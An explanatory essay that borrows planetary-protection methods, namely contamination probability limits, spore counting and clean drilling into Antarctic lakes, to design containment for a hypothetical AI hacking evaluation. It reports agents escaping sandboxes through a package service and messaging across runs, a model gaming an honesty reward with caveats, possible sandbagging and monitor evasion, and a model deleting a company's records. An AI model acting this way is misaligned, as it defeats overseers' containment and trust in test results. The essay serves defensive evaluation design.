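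The company also needs to decide how many such tests to plan for. If developers together ran 100 a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in any given year would be about 10 per cent. The Florence group faced the same problem with Mars. The studies behind COSPAR's standard allowed for as many as 60 missions, according to Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*.

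When countries share a limit on the chance of contamination, they need to decide what to do if one of them exceeds its share. In 1967 some scientists argued that the United States could relax its sterilization standards because a Soviet probe might already have contaminated Mars. Sagan and colleagues compared this to walking through a dry forest with someone who throws a lighted match. The match might go out, so his carelessness is no reason to throw more, and a careful companion might teach him caution. The same reply applies to an AI developer who cites a competitor's weaker containment to justify relaxing its own, since one company's breach does not make the next one harmless.

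### Why one fault can affect every run

All these calculations treat runs as independent, but runs in the same set-up share their faults, much as microbes on one lander share a landing site. Anthropic's six bad runs all depended on one misunderstanding, and four of them on the same fictional company name. The 141,006 runs therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

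Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the evaluator in the hypothetical test has left every sandbox connected to the internet. Suppose also that each run then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach, and that breaches are otherwise impossible. The average chance of a breach is 1 in 100,000 per run, well within the borrowed limit.

| | If runs were independent | With one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
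| Chance of at least one breach in 10,000 runs | About 10 per cent | About 1 per cent |
| Average number of breaches when any occur | About 1 | About 10 |

With the shared fault, a breach is less likely, but several breaches are more likely to happen together. Even the 1 per cent chance is ten times the company's limit for the whole test.

It also means that the company should count set-ups rather than runs. Ten thousand clean runs would be good evidence that this particular set-up was sound, but by then the test would be over, and the runs would be weak evidence about the next set-up the evaluator builds. To show by counting that fewer than 1 in 1,000 set-ups have such a fault, the evaluator would need about 3,000 clean set-ups. Twenty clean set-ups would rule out only fault rates above about 14 per cent.

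AI agents can also make runs dependent on one another by sharing what they find, as OpenAI's agents did through the package service. Microbes on a lander have no equivalent, and a calculation based on isolated runs would leave out this danger.

However, a shared fault is often easier to find than a rare accident. A tester can check for an internet connection in seconds by trying to reach an outside address from inside a sandbox, and would learn more about the connection from that one check than from thousands of runs in which the model happened not to use it.

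### What an assurance case can add

An assurance case is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a safety goal. COSPAR's policy allows mission teams to use one to address the probability of contamination, and NASA brought people with experience of writing them into the M-FORCE project. For the hacking test, the goal might be to keep the chance that any run acts on an outside system at or below 1 in 1,000. The company could divide this goal into smaller claims, each with evidence that a reviewer could check.

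| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The sandboxes cannot reach the internet | Attempts to connect from inside every sandbox, before the test and after any change | One successful connection |
| The link to the model carries nothing else | Attacks on the link by skilled testers | Any other traffic on the link |
| Runs cannot exchange information | A list of every shared service, and attempts to pass a message through each | A message that gets through |
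| Staff can stop a run before it does harm | Drills in which testers open a route on purpose and time the response | A drill that staff notice too late |

This lets the company use evidence that a count of clean runs leaves out, such as the network's design and the results of drills. It also makes the assumptions visible. In the hypothetical test, the claim that the sandboxes are offline would appear with no evidence, and someone would have to check it before the test could begin.

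The company can still put probabilities on the claims, but the National Research Council's objection applies to them too. If a check before the test misses an open connection 1 time in 20, the 1 in 100 chance of a fault becomes a 1 in 2,000 chance of running the test with an open connection, which is within the limit. But if the checkers rely on the same mistaken network diagram as the people who built the sandboxes, they might miss an open connection half the time, which would raise the chance to 1 in 200, or five times the limit. Testing the connection directly is better than reviewing the diagram because it doesn't depend on the builders' beliefs.

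A well-written case can also be wrong. It may omit a route its writers haven't thought of, and a company that wants to start its test has a reason to accept weak evidence. Stating in advance what would defeat each claim gives some protection. Before July, a case for OpenAI's sandboxes would have needed a claim that agents could not use the package service to reach the internet, but an internal team had already noticed them doing it. Under a rule that a defeated claim stops the test, OpenAI would have had to halt its hacking runs until it could support the claim again.

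## Sterilizing equipment and proving that it is clean

Every calculation of the probability of contamination starts with the number of organisms aboard, which is also the factor engineers can control most. For Mars landers, COSPAR currently limits this number directly. It is called the bioburden, the number of living organisms that a defined test finds on or in a spacecraft. Engineers have to reduce the bioburden, prove that they have done so, and keep it low until the lander reaches Mars.

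### Cleaning a lander

Engineers assemble Mars landers in cleanrooms, which have filtered air and strict rules about clothing. More than 70 per cent of the contamination in a cleanroom comes from the people working there, according to Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich's *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook* (2026). Flakes of skin and droplets from a cough can carry microbes, so workers wear hooded coveralls, masks, gloves and boots, and check one another's clothing. ESA also recommends training security guards, who might otherwise enter at night without the right clothes.

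Staff regularly wipe the hardware with alcohol. Spores can survive that, so engineers also bake many parts at 110 to 200°C, in air as dry as they can manage, because drying out makes microbes easier to kill. Heat reaches places that a cloth cannot, although microbes trapped between two bolted surfaces take twice as long to kill, and those buried in paint or glue take ten times as long. Baking can also damage a spacecraft, because two metals in a joint may expand by different amounts and distort it, and solder may develop cracks that show up only later.

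Hydrogen peroxide vapour can sterilize parts that cannot take the heat. At the concentrations ESA normally uses, it kills 90 per cent of the spores on a surface about every three minutes. But it does not get inside solid materials, and it can corrode silver, harden seals and weaken Velcro. Engineers check that the vapour has reached a hard-to-reach corner by placing spores of known resistance there beforehand and seeing whether any survive.

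Clean parts can be contaminated again during assembly and testing. In one of ESA's planning examples, the number of spores on a part rises by 40 per cent during assembly, doubles in a vacuum test and rises by another 30 per cent in a vibration test, so the part ends up with 3.6 times as many as it started with. Teams therefore cover the hardware whenever nobody is working on it. NASA sealed each finished Viking lander in a bioshield before baking it, so that nothing could settle on the lander after it left the oven.

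### Counting spores

Nobody can count every microbe on a spacecraft, so engineers count spores as an indicator of the rest. The Viking scientists chose spores because they withstand dry heat and seemed most likely to survive a trip to Mars, according to NASA's planetary protection handbook (2024).

To take a sample, a technician rubs a damp swab over 25 square centimetres of the surface three times, in a different direction each time. Laboratory staff shake the microbes off into water and heat it to 80°C for 15 minutes, which kills most active cells but leaves the spores alive. They then spread the water on nutrient jelly, keep it at 32°C for 72 hours and count the colonies that grow.

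They then correct for losses. A swab picks up about 45 per cent of the spores, and the laboratory uses 80 per cent of the liquid. A single colony from a single swab therefore stands for a surprisingly large number of spores per square metre:

1 ÷ (0.0025 × 0.45 × 0.8) ≈ 1,100

Because one colony makes so much difference, teams pool many samples and use larger wipes on larger areas. They also include blanks, swabs that a technician wets and puts away without touching the spacecraft. If a blank grows a colony, the spore came from the technician or the laboratory.

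COSPAR sets these limits for Mars landers:

| Hardware | Most spores allowed |
|---|---|
| Exposed surfaces, on average | 300 per square metre |
| Exposed surfaces, in total | 300,000 |
| Whole lander, including spores inside joints and materials | 500,000 |
| Surfaces of a lander that looks for life, or of just the parts that handle its samples | 30 |

Exposed surfaces include any inside the lander that air can reach. A lander with more than 1,000 square metres of exposed surface has to average fewer than 300 spores per square metre to stay under the total. The limit of 30 also applies to hardware that enters a Special Region.

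COSPAR traces the three looser limits to earlier probability calculations, but the limits also closely match what NASA achieved on Viking by cleaning alone. Before baking, the first lander had about 254,000 spores on its surfaces and the second about 201,000. The first averaged 317 per square metre, which would narrowly fail the limit on spores per square metre. The limits seem to reflect what careful cleaning could achieve in 1975 at least as much as what Mars can tolerate.

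### Heating from 300,000 spores to 30

Engineers measure how fast heat kills spores by the D-value, the time needed at a given temperature to kill 90 per cent of them. At 125°C, the D-value for a dry surface is 30 minutes. Reducing 300,000 spores to 30 takes four tenfold reductions, which would need two hours if all the spores were equally hardy, but Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich give a much longer time for the fourth reduction.

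| Tenfold reductions | Spores left | Time at 125°C if all spores were alike | Time ESA requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | None | None |
| 1 | 30,000 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 3,000 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 3 | 300 | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 4 | 30 | 2 hours | 35.4 hours |

The time rises sharply because some spores in cleanrooms are far hardier than average. After 90 minutes nearly all the ordinary spores are dead, and most of the survivors are hardy ones. ESA's figures are what you would expect if 1 spore in 1,000 had a D-value of 35.4 hours. Microbiologists found one such hardy species, *Bacillus canaveralius*, in cleanrooms during Viking's assembly. Its spores are about 30 times more resistant to dry heat than those of the usual test species.

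For the same reason, engineers cannot add up the reductions from separate treatments. Two treatments that would each achieve three tenfold reductions alone do not achieve six together, because the spores that survive the first are the hardest for the second to kill.

ESA's figures can be used to compare Viking's heat treatment with that of Perseverance, the NASA rover launched in 2020 to collect Martian rock. The data for Viking come from the National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars*, and the data for Perseverance come from a presentation that the National Academies published.

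| Hardware | Treatment | ESA's time for four tenfold reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Coldest parts of the Viking landers | 30 hours at 111.7°C | About 53 hours |
| Carousel for Perseverance's drill bits | 141 hours at 110°C | 56.4 hours |
| Perseverance's sample tubes | 89 hours at 125°C | 35.4 hours |
| Perseverance's tube storage | 29 hours at 150°C | 3.2 hours |

NASA credited Viking's heat treatment with four tenfold reductions, which would have left about 25 spores on the first lander. By ESA's present figures, the treatment achieved only three in the coldest parts. If the whole lander had been heated only as much as those parts, about 250 spores would have survived. Much of it was hotter for longer, so the real number was probably lower.

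Perseverance's team sterilized the parts that handle samples, rather than baking the finished rover, and held the rest to the ordinary limits. The team collected more than 16,000 samples during assembly and estimated a total of 373,000 spores, about 25 per cent below the limit of 500,000, according to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* (2023). A barrier inside the rover helps keep dirt from the other parts away from the sampling hardware. The rover also carries "witness" tubes, which record any contamination from Earth inside the sampling system, as NASA JPL's *Biological Cleanliness* describes. Scientists can later compare these tubes with the rock samples.

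### Why nobody counts the last 30

A team infers the figure of 30 by counting the spores before the heat treatment and dividing by the reduction that the treatment should achieve. COSPAR accepts this as proof, and ESA does not count the spores again afterwards.

Counting spores would reveal little anyway. Suppose a lander has 30 spores spread over 1,000 square metres. If technicians wipe a fifth of the surface, they will pass over six spores on average. A wipe picks up about 20 per cent of them, and the laboratory may culture only a quarter of the liquid from the wipes, so the average result would be 0.3 colonies, and about three counts in four would find none. Even a lander with ten times too many spores would produce only about three colonies. The technicians might also add spores of their own while taking the samples.

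The inference depends on the starting number of spores, the temperature of the coldest part and how hardy the spores are. Engineers can measure the first two on the spacecraft, but they have to estimate hardiness from laboratory work on other spores. Viking shows the weakness of this method, because even decades after launch, a new estimate of hardiness can change the result by a factor of ten.

### What the count misses

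The standard test detects less than 0.1 per cent of the organisms on a spacecraft, according to an estimate that Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich cite, so a plate with no colonies does not show that the hardware is sterile. The test counts only microbes that form spores, use oxygen and grow within three days on one type of nutrient gel. It may therefore miss some of the microbes best suited to Mars, which has almost no oxygen.

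Most of the uncounted organisms are probably easier to kill than spores, which is the usual reason for not counting them. But the hardy cleanroom species showed that the test organism was not the toughest one aboard. ESA now also tries to grow microbes without oxygen, and is starting to read DNA from its cleanrooms to see which species could survive in space. So far it uses these methods only for research, and still certifies spacecraft by the spore count.

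### Organisms that nobody can sterilize

Some future cargo would be useless if it were sterile. Astronauts carry their own microbes, and a settlement might use bacteria to make plastics or food. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (Nattermann, Stork and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting such organisms' ability to spread instead of their number. The paper comes from Pioneer Labs, a Californian laboratory that engineers bacteria for Mars, and calls its proposal PRIM, for "Propagation Restricted, Inert on Mars".

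The researchers expose a huge number of cells to one harsh Martian condition, keep all other conditions favourable and watch for growth. One strain did not grow during 69 days without food or, in a separate test, during 56 days with very little available water. As with clean runs of an AI test, if none of *N* cells grows, the chance that any one cell can grow is below about 3/*N*, with 95 per cent confidence. The researchers then multiply the results of the two tests.

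| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Upper limit on a cell's chance of growing without food | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Upper limit on a cell's chance of growing with very little water | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The two multiplied | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Cells in a 1,000-litre tank | 10¹⁷ |
| Chance of contamination if the whole tank spills | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

This is about 560 times below the limit of 1 in 10,000. But the result depends on multiplication. The water test alone could not rule out growth in as many as 15,000 of the cells in the tank.

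Multiplying is valid only if the two conditions stop growth independently. Nattermann and colleagues argue that hunger and dryness act in different ways, and that the factor of 560 leaves room for error. But a burst tank would spill nutrients along with the bacteria, so the cells might not starve at first. Even when starved, more than half the cells in one culture were still alive after 69 days. The test could also miss slow growth, because one cell among 100 billion would have had to divide about every two days for its descendants to be detectable by the end.

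The calculation also leaves out very thin films of water on Mars and underground places that might be habitable. Nattermann and colleagues present PRIM, which applies to identified organisms, as an addition to the spore limits, and ask other specialists to scrutinize it.

### Test answers that leak

The comparisons with AI from here on are inferences. In the hypothetical hacking test, the equipment to keep clean is the tasks, instructions and sandboxes. Leaked answers can contaminate it through the training data or, as happened at Hugging Face, during the test.

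Searching the training data for the answers and deleting them is a bit like wiping a lander with alcohol. The search catches exact copies but may miss a translation or a loose description, so the company also needs a way to measure what is left.

The test could start with a blank, a run in which the testers describe a task to the model but give it no access to the software that contains the flag. Each flag is a random string, so a model that produces the right one has almost certainly seen it before. Failing to produce the flag is weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the task, because it may have learned how to solve the task without memorizing the flag.

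New tasks would help show whether answers had leaked into the model's training data. Suppose the model captures 80 per cent of the flags in 200 published tasks, but only 60 per cent in 200 tasks that experts wrote after its training ended. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The new tasks might simply be harder, so the company should also try both sets on an older model trained before the first set was published. If the older model does equally well on both, leaked answers are the most likely explanation, and 60 per cent is the better estimate of the new model's skill.

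Records of a test on new tasks will contain working solutions. The company could spoil its next evaluation by training a model on these records, because the tasks would no longer be new to that model. It should store the records separately from its training data, much as engineers cover a part after baking it to keep it clean.

### Models that recognize a test

Testers can try to remove cues such as odd company names, but a model may still expect a test. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code. It did this even when the instructions mentioned no reviewer, apparently because other tasks had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Cleaning one test's materials would not have removed a habit the model had picked up elsewhere.

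Models can also mistake real systems for a simulation, as they may have done in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the sandbox, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

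How much it matters that the model recognizes a test depends on what the company wants to measure. The hacking test is openly a test, and its score measures what the model can do when it tries, so recognition does little harm unless the model holds back. But recognition could ruin a test of whether the model would attack a stranger's server during ordinary work.

### Checking the sandbox before every evaluation

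In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of practices. By default, a sandbox should have no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model. The keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify all this before every evaluation.

Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. During this test, people should supervise closely, the internet should stay disconnected, and ideally a second sandbox should surround the first. Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot finish a task is more likely to look for a way around it.

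These checks will probably find something. When Anthropic searched records of its own recent evaluations, it found several badly configured sandboxes that models had made use of, although none of these cases compromised an outside system.

Before spacecraft engineers put a clean lander in a vacuum chamber, they run the whole test without it to measure how much contamination the chamber itself produces. The company could similarly run its hacking test with a simple program in place of the model, and have that program try the connections that its assurance case rules out. The program would find only the openings its programmers had thought of, so the model's own attempt to escape would still be useful.

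Suppose the evaluator has prepared a separate sandbox for each of the 10,000 runs, and the program finds that 40 can reach the internet because somebody built them from an old template. If the company had checked only 100 sandboxes at random, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the 40. Engineers have to rely on samples because they cannot swab a whole lander, but a program can check every sandbox in minutes.

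### A subject that reacts to being measured

The biggest difference between the two kinds of testing is that a model may respond to being measured, while a spore's survival in an oven does not depend on whether anyone plans to count it. Microbes can adapt to cleaning, which is why ESA advises cleaners to alternate between chemicals, but they do not adapt to being counted.

AI developers often use the same score to train a model and to judge it, so the model can adapt to the measurement. In the February training run, for example, Anthropic rewarded the model for honesty, and the model learned to earn the reward by piling on disclaimers and caveats, so its score could rise without it becoming more honest.

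This problem largely does not affect checks on the equipment. An open internet connection or a leaked answer in the training data is still there when somebody checks for it. The exception is the check in which the model tries to escape the sandbox, since it might not try hard, or might find a way out and not report it. A reported failure to escape is therefore only weak evidence that the sandbox has no hole, although a reported escape proves that it has one. Monitoring during the test has a similar limit, because a capable model may be able to avoid whatever the monitors look for.

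Inferring the final result from the process, as engineers do with the last 30 spores, works much less well for AI models. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 3,000 of 10,000 simulated runs, and a round of extra training cuts this to 300. Three more rounds would leave 0.3 only if each cut the number by the same factor. Engineers made the same assumption about spores and were wrong about the hardy ones, but they could grow those spores, measure them and lengthen the treatment. The harmful behaviour that survives training may be behaviour that the model shows only when it does not recognize a test, and then more simulated runs of the same kind would never reveal it.

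The score on the hacking test is still useful as a minimum estimate of the model's skill. Once the company has ruled out leaks and cheating, a high score on new tasks is good evidence of skill. A low score might mean a weak model, a faulty test or a model that held back. The researchers in the hypothetical company expected between 65 and 90 per cent. If the model scores 40, they should check whether the test was faulty or the model held back before they relax any precautions.

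PRIM suggests a precaution that depends less on how the model behaves in a test. The company could make sure that a model outside its sandbox would lack what it needs to keep running, such as its own weights and passwords for rented computers. However, a model could look for passwords, unlike a bacterium, which cannot go looking for water. The sandbox must still work, because a model can also do damage without spreading. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records while its weights stayed where they were.

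## Sampling lakes sealed under Antarctic ice

Even when equipment is clean, getting it into the place scientists want to study can cause damage. Scientists have faced this problem at the lakes beneath the Antarctic ice sheet. Heat from the rock melts the bottom of the ice, and the water collects under as much as four kilometres of it. Siegert and Kennicutt's *Governance of the Exploration of Subglacial Antarctica* (2018) reports more than 400 known lakes. The largest, Lake Vostok, is over 200 kilometres long.

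Lake Vostok has had no contact with the atmosphere for more than 15 million years, according to the National Research Council's *Exploration of Antarctic Subglacial Aquatic Environments* (2007). Any microbes there may have evolved separately for much of that time, and the mud on the lake floor may hold a longer record of the climate than the ice above it. Radar can locate the water, but nobody can learn what lives in it without making a hole, which can let in microbes and chemicals from the surface. Rivers under the ice may then carry them to other lakes.

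Before anyone had reached the water, scientists studied lake water that had frozen onto the underside of the ice. Published cell counts ranged from a few per millilitre to 10,000. Many scientists suspected that drilling had introduced microbes into the samples, so researchers could not agree whether the lake held life.

### The rules for making a hole

The Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol, often called the Madrid Protocol, requires an environmental assessment before any activity begins. A project that enters a lake needs at least an Initial Environmental Evaluation. One that could have a larger impact may need a Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation, which other treaty countries can read and criticize before work starts.

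In 2007 the National Research Council proposed a limit of 100 microbial cells per millilitre for anything that enters a lake. It judged that a drill could not be as sterile as COSPAR requires some spacecraft to be, because it picks up microbes at every depth as it passes through kilometres of ice. The limit is instead based on the cleanest ice just above the lake. That ice already releases its microbes into the water as it melts, so a drill that meets the limit adds nothing more concentrated than what arrives naturally. COSPAR reasons in much the same way when it asks whether similar material already falls to Earth.

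The Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR), which coordinates research on the continent, followed in 2011 with its *code of conduct for the exploration and research of subglacial aquatic environments*. Under the code, drillers should assume that there is water and life below them unless they have evidence to the contrary, keep records of sterility tests, and publish what they learn at each step. The code rates sites near the sea as less risky because fewer lakes lie downstream. Like the National Research Council, SCAR wants countries to leave some lakes untouched for future generations.

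Under one of the code's standards, contaminants should not be expected to change the "measurable chemical properties" of a lake. Siegert and Kennicutt point out that this depends on how much the instruments can detect. A team with poor instruments would therefore find it easier to comply. A rule that an AI test must have no detectable effect outside its sandbox would have the same weakness, because poor monitoring would make it easier to meet.

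### Four projects

| Lake | Ice above it | Method | Evidence of cleanliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vostok | 3,769 m | Mechanical drill in kerosene-based fluid | Fluid mixed with the samples | Reached in February 2012; samples heavily contaminated |
| Ellsworth | More than 3,000 m | Clean hot water | None from the lake | Abandoned in December 2012 |
| Whillans | 801 m | Clean hot water | Drilling water held about a thousandth as many cells as the lake | Reached in January 2013; living microbes found |
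| Mercer | 1,087 m | Clean hot water | Monitored in the same way as Whillans | Reached in December 2018; water and mud collected |

The Russian team at Vostok extended an old hole it had drilled for ice cores. Aviation kerosene and a denser chemical kept the hole from closing. When the drill broke through, the pressure in the lake was higher than in the hole, and water rushed up so fast that the crew had to rescue the drill. A year later, they found frozen lake water 386 metres up the hole. *Recoverable autonomous sonde (RECAS) for environmental exploration of Antarctic subglacial lakes* (Talalay, Zagorodnov and colleagues, 2014) describes how the water had mixed with the drilling fluid on the way up. The upward rush probably kept much of the kerosene out of the lake, but it spoiled the sample.

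*Clean subglacial access* (Makinson and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaner method that a British team designed for Lake Ellsworth. The team planned to melt a hole through the ice with water that it had filtered, treated with ultraviolet light and heated to 90°C. After a series of equipment problems, it could not connect this main hole to a cavity in the ice that formed part of the water-recovery system, and it gave up without reaching the lake. On later projects, a pump in such a cavity lowered the water level in the hole before the drill broke through, so lake water flowed up into the hole rather than drilling water pouring into the lake.

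The American team at Whillans chose an easier lake. It is about 2.2 metres deep, drains towards the sea, and refills within a decade, according to *Microbial sulfur transformations in sediments from Subglacial Lake Whillans*. The team tested its water treatment in a laboratory and then on an ice shelf, where it drilled through 56 metres of floating ice into the sea. At the lake, the team sampled the drilling water before and after treatment, and again as it returned from the hole. At a depth of about 700 metres, the team stopped drilling to inspect the hole and sample the water inside, as Achberger and colleagues describe in *Microbial Community Structure of Subglacial Lake Whillans, West Antarctica*.

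Michaud, Vick-Majors and colleagues (2020) report in *Environmentally clean access to Antarctic subglacial aquatic environments* that the treated drilling water held about 1,000 times fewer cells than the lake. The lake held roughly 130,000 cells per millilitre, which would put the drilling water near the limit of 100. The team could also tell the two apart by their different mixes of microbes and by their conductivity. Dissolved salts made the lake water conduct electricity more than 100 times better, so a simple meter would have detected a sample that was half drilling water.

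Pausing to inspect the hole left less time for research, because the drill began a second branch when it went back down and the team spent about 12 hours correcting this. At Mercer, a team with several of the same drillers worked more slowly and avoided the problem. They kept the hole open for about ten days and brought up 60 litres of lake water. But even clean drilling can disturb a lake. When the drill broke through, debris from the lowest ice fell in and may have settled on the mud that the team later sampled.

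### How clean is clean enough

Contamination was less of a problem at Whillans because the lake held so many cells. The table shows what would happen if drilling water with 100 cells per millilitre made up a tenth of a sample.

| Cells per millilitre in the lake | Share of cells in the sample that came from drilling |
|---|---|
| 130,000 | About 0.01 per cent |
| 10,000 | About 0.1 per cent |
| 100 | 10 per cent |
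| 5 | About 70 per cent |

Equipment clean enough to give an excellent result at Whillans could give a worthless one at a lake with almost no life. A team therefore cannot know how clean its equipment must be until it has measured how much life the lake holds, which is a good reason to prepare for a lake with almost none.

AI tests have a similar difficulty. Leaked answers that add one percentage point to a model's score hardly matter if the model would capture 60 per cent of the flags without them, but they double the score of a model that would otherwise capture 1 per cent. A test for a rare or newly emerging ability therefore needs cleaner materials than a test for an ability the model clearly has.

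### A hole that closes behind the probe

*Antarctic subglacial lakes*, a summary on the Antarctic Environments Portal, describes only two lakes as cleanly sampled, Whillans and Mercer. Both lie near the edge of the ice sheet. China is now trying to sample Lake Qilin, which is far inland. The lake is about 42 kilometres long and lies under some 3,600 metres of ice (Talalay 2025, *General concept and laboratory testing of a deep hot-water drilling system*).

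The team planned to reach the lake in January or February 2026. On 5 February its hot-water drill reached 3,413 metres, beyond the method's previous record of 2,540 metres, as Sixth Tone's *Ice, Ice, Maybe* reports. The drill apparently stopped in the ice above the lake. China Daily's *Antarctic feat* (2026) shows the ring of ultraviolet lamps that sterilized the drill and hose at the top of the hole.

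The team plans to finish with RECAS, a probe with a heated tip at each end. It melts its way down, unwinding a power cable from a coil inside itself. The water above it refreezes, sealing the hole before the probe reaches the lake. The probe then collects samples and melts its way back up without ever opening a hole between the lake and the air.

This protection limits the size of the sample. The 2014 design carries twelve 120-millilitre bottles, less than 1.5 litres in total, compared with 60 litres from Mercer. A probe that fails may also stay in the ice permanently.

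As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported entering Lake Qilin, although Sun Bo's *What Lies Hidden Beneath the Antarctic Ice?* (2026), a June newspaper article, reads as though the probe had already sampled it. In August, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Updating Thermal Head of Recoverable Autonomous Sonde (RECAS) for Better Drilling Performance*, described the visit as still to come. They had rebuilt the probe's heated tip because the old one could not withstand the pressure at the lake, and expected to use the new one in the coming season. China's next expedition left on 7 November, according to People's Daily's *China kicks off 43rd Antarctic scientific expedition* (2026).

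### What drillers' methods suggest for AI tests

None of these teams was thinking about AI, so applying their methods to a hacking test is an extrapolation. The easiest method to copy is moving gradually from laboratory to ice shelf to coastal lake. An AI company could begin with a model it has already released, on a network with nothing valuable attached, and bring in the new model once the sandbox has contained the old one. However, success at an easy site does not guarantee success at a harder one. RECAS had worked in Antarctic field tests with a tip that would have failed at Lake Qilin, and a sandbox that contains an older model may not contain a stronger one.

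Drillers clean their tools and leave the lake as it is. For an AI company, this means putting the restrictions in the sandbox rather than in the model. If the company trained its model to avoid the internet just before the test, it would be testing a different model from the one it had built. A written instruction to stay within the test is less of a problem, because testers can remove it afterwards without changing the model.

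Testers could take measurements at several points, as was done at Whillans, recording what the model tries to send, what gets past the sandbox's filter and what comes back. If a forbidden request appears only in the first record, the filter blocked it. If it also appears in the second, the sandbox has a hole, and testers can find it before running the other 9,000 attempts.

The Whillans team could recognize its own contamination because it had samples of the drilling water. The National Research Council also wanted an archive of what each project had introduced. AI testers should likewise keep a copy of every instruction, tool and document the model received. If someone later finds a solution to a test task in one of those documents, the testers can remove the affected tasks and keep the rest of the score. Testers could also reserve some tasks that no model has seen, like lakes left untouched,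 in case people later dispute whether high scores reflect skill.

At Kohnen, a German station in Antarctica, water entered a deep hole in the 2006–07 season and mixed with the drilling fluid. The team decided not to drill into the refrozen water because the ice would be contaminated. AI testers lose less by stopping, since they can restart from a fresh copy of the model, but they may find it harder to see that something has gone wrong. The core from Vostok was visibly white and porous, whereas a run in which the model gained unauthorized access to the answers may look unusually successful.

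### What a sealed test leaves out

A lake contains the same microbes whether or not the drill has a link to the surface, but a model's hacking ability depends partly on the resources it can access. Human hackers read manuals, download tools and look up newly published flaws. A model in an empty sandbox can't do any of this, so its score may understate what it could do for a real attacker. AISI gave its models internet access in July partly to make its tests more realistic.

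There are several options between an empty sandbox and the open internet.

| What the model can reach | What this adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task itself | The safest baseline | It probably understates ability |
| Copies of tools and documents that staff load beforehand | Much of what a hacker would look up | Staff may leave out something useful |
| An imitation internet that the testers run | Practice in finding and choosing targets | The model may recognize it as fake |
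| Approved outside addresses | Current information | The opening may carry more than testers intend |
| The open internet | Full realism | Strangers' computers are within reach |

Loading copies beforehand resembles RECAS because the way in is closed before the model starts work. Allowing connections to approved addresses weakens containment more than it seems to, because agents can use limited access to gain more, as OpenAI's did with the package service. Even read-only web access can let information out, because the model can put a message in the address of a page it requests.

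The company can measure how much each step toward realism raises the model's score. Suppose the model captures 60 per cent of the flags in an empty sandbox and 72 per cent with copied tools and documents. If 72 per cent already triggers the company's strictest safeguards, a higher score would not change its decision, so there is little reason to risk live access. More realism is worth considering only if the result falls just short of a threshold. Even then, the company could first add more material to the sandbox or have experts help the model.

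Internet access makes the test more realistic, but it can also make the score less accurate. If the model scores five points higher with a live connection, it may have found useful tools or looked up the answers. Testers can tell which only if they use new tasks or read the records closely.

### Access on purpose, with an automatic stop

The practices that Anthropic set out in August allow exceptions for any tests that still need internet access. For an unreleased model, the company works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. Access therefore depends on showing that they can do this, as well as on having a good reason for it.

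Every prompt should state the exercise's targets, permitted actions and network limits. A live monitor receives the same statement and watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the stated scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. The statement restrains only a model that follows instructions, but it also lets the monitor check the model's behavior against a defined scope. In a hacking test, the model is supposed to attack servers, and without a list the monitor would have to guess which ones.

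The stop also has to be fast. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took roughly five actions a minute. If a person had needed an hour to respond to an alert, the agents would have taken nearly 300 more actions. The monitor that Anthropic built for its own tests blocks a suspicious action before the sandbox carries it out, then ends the task and alerts a person.

Automatic stops can distort the score, however. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 1 harmless action in 10,000. A run of 500 actions would end early about 5 per cent of the time, but a run of 5,000 actions would do so about 39 per cent of the time. The test would therefore understate the model's ability most on hard tasks, which matter most and tend to take longest. Testers should review each stop and repeat the run after a false alarm instead of counting it as a failure.

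A model might also learn to avoid the monitor if training penalizes it for being caught. Anthropic modified the version of the monitor it uses during training to reduce this incentive. A company that trains on records of stopped runs could create the same problem by accident.

### Access terms for the hacking test

Open internet access is hard to justify for the hypothetical test. Models took unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of AISI's runs. Suppose the company wanted only 20 runs with open access and kept its limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach. At AISI's rate, the monitor could miss no more than about 1 violation in 1,600. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to plant nearly 5,000 violations in an offline rehearsal, and the monitor would have to catch every one.

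A better-designed test might yield a lower rate than AISI's, because some of AISI's tasks appeared unsolvable within the rules. A rate one-tenth of AISI's would require about 500 planted violations. Software could generate that many, but they may be easier to recognize than the violations of a new, more capable model.

The company could instead agree these terms with its evaluator:

| Stage | Runs | Access | Condition for moving on |
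|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | 500 with the company's previous model | Only the task | Nothing gets out, and the monitor catches every planted violation |
| Supervised start | 100 with the new model | Only the task | Staff read every record and find no violation that the monitor missed |
| Main test | 9,900 with the new model | Only the task in half the runs; copied tools and documents in the rest | The test ends here |

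If the model tries to leave the declared scope and the sandbox blocks it, the monitor ends the run and a person reviews what happened. If anything reaches an outside computer or passes from one run to another, all the runs stop, because the others probably share the fault. They also stop if the monitor fails. The evaluator may restart only after it has found the cause and repeated the rehearsal. Under these terms, OpenAI could not have restarted its tests in July until it had found out that its agents were exchanging messages.

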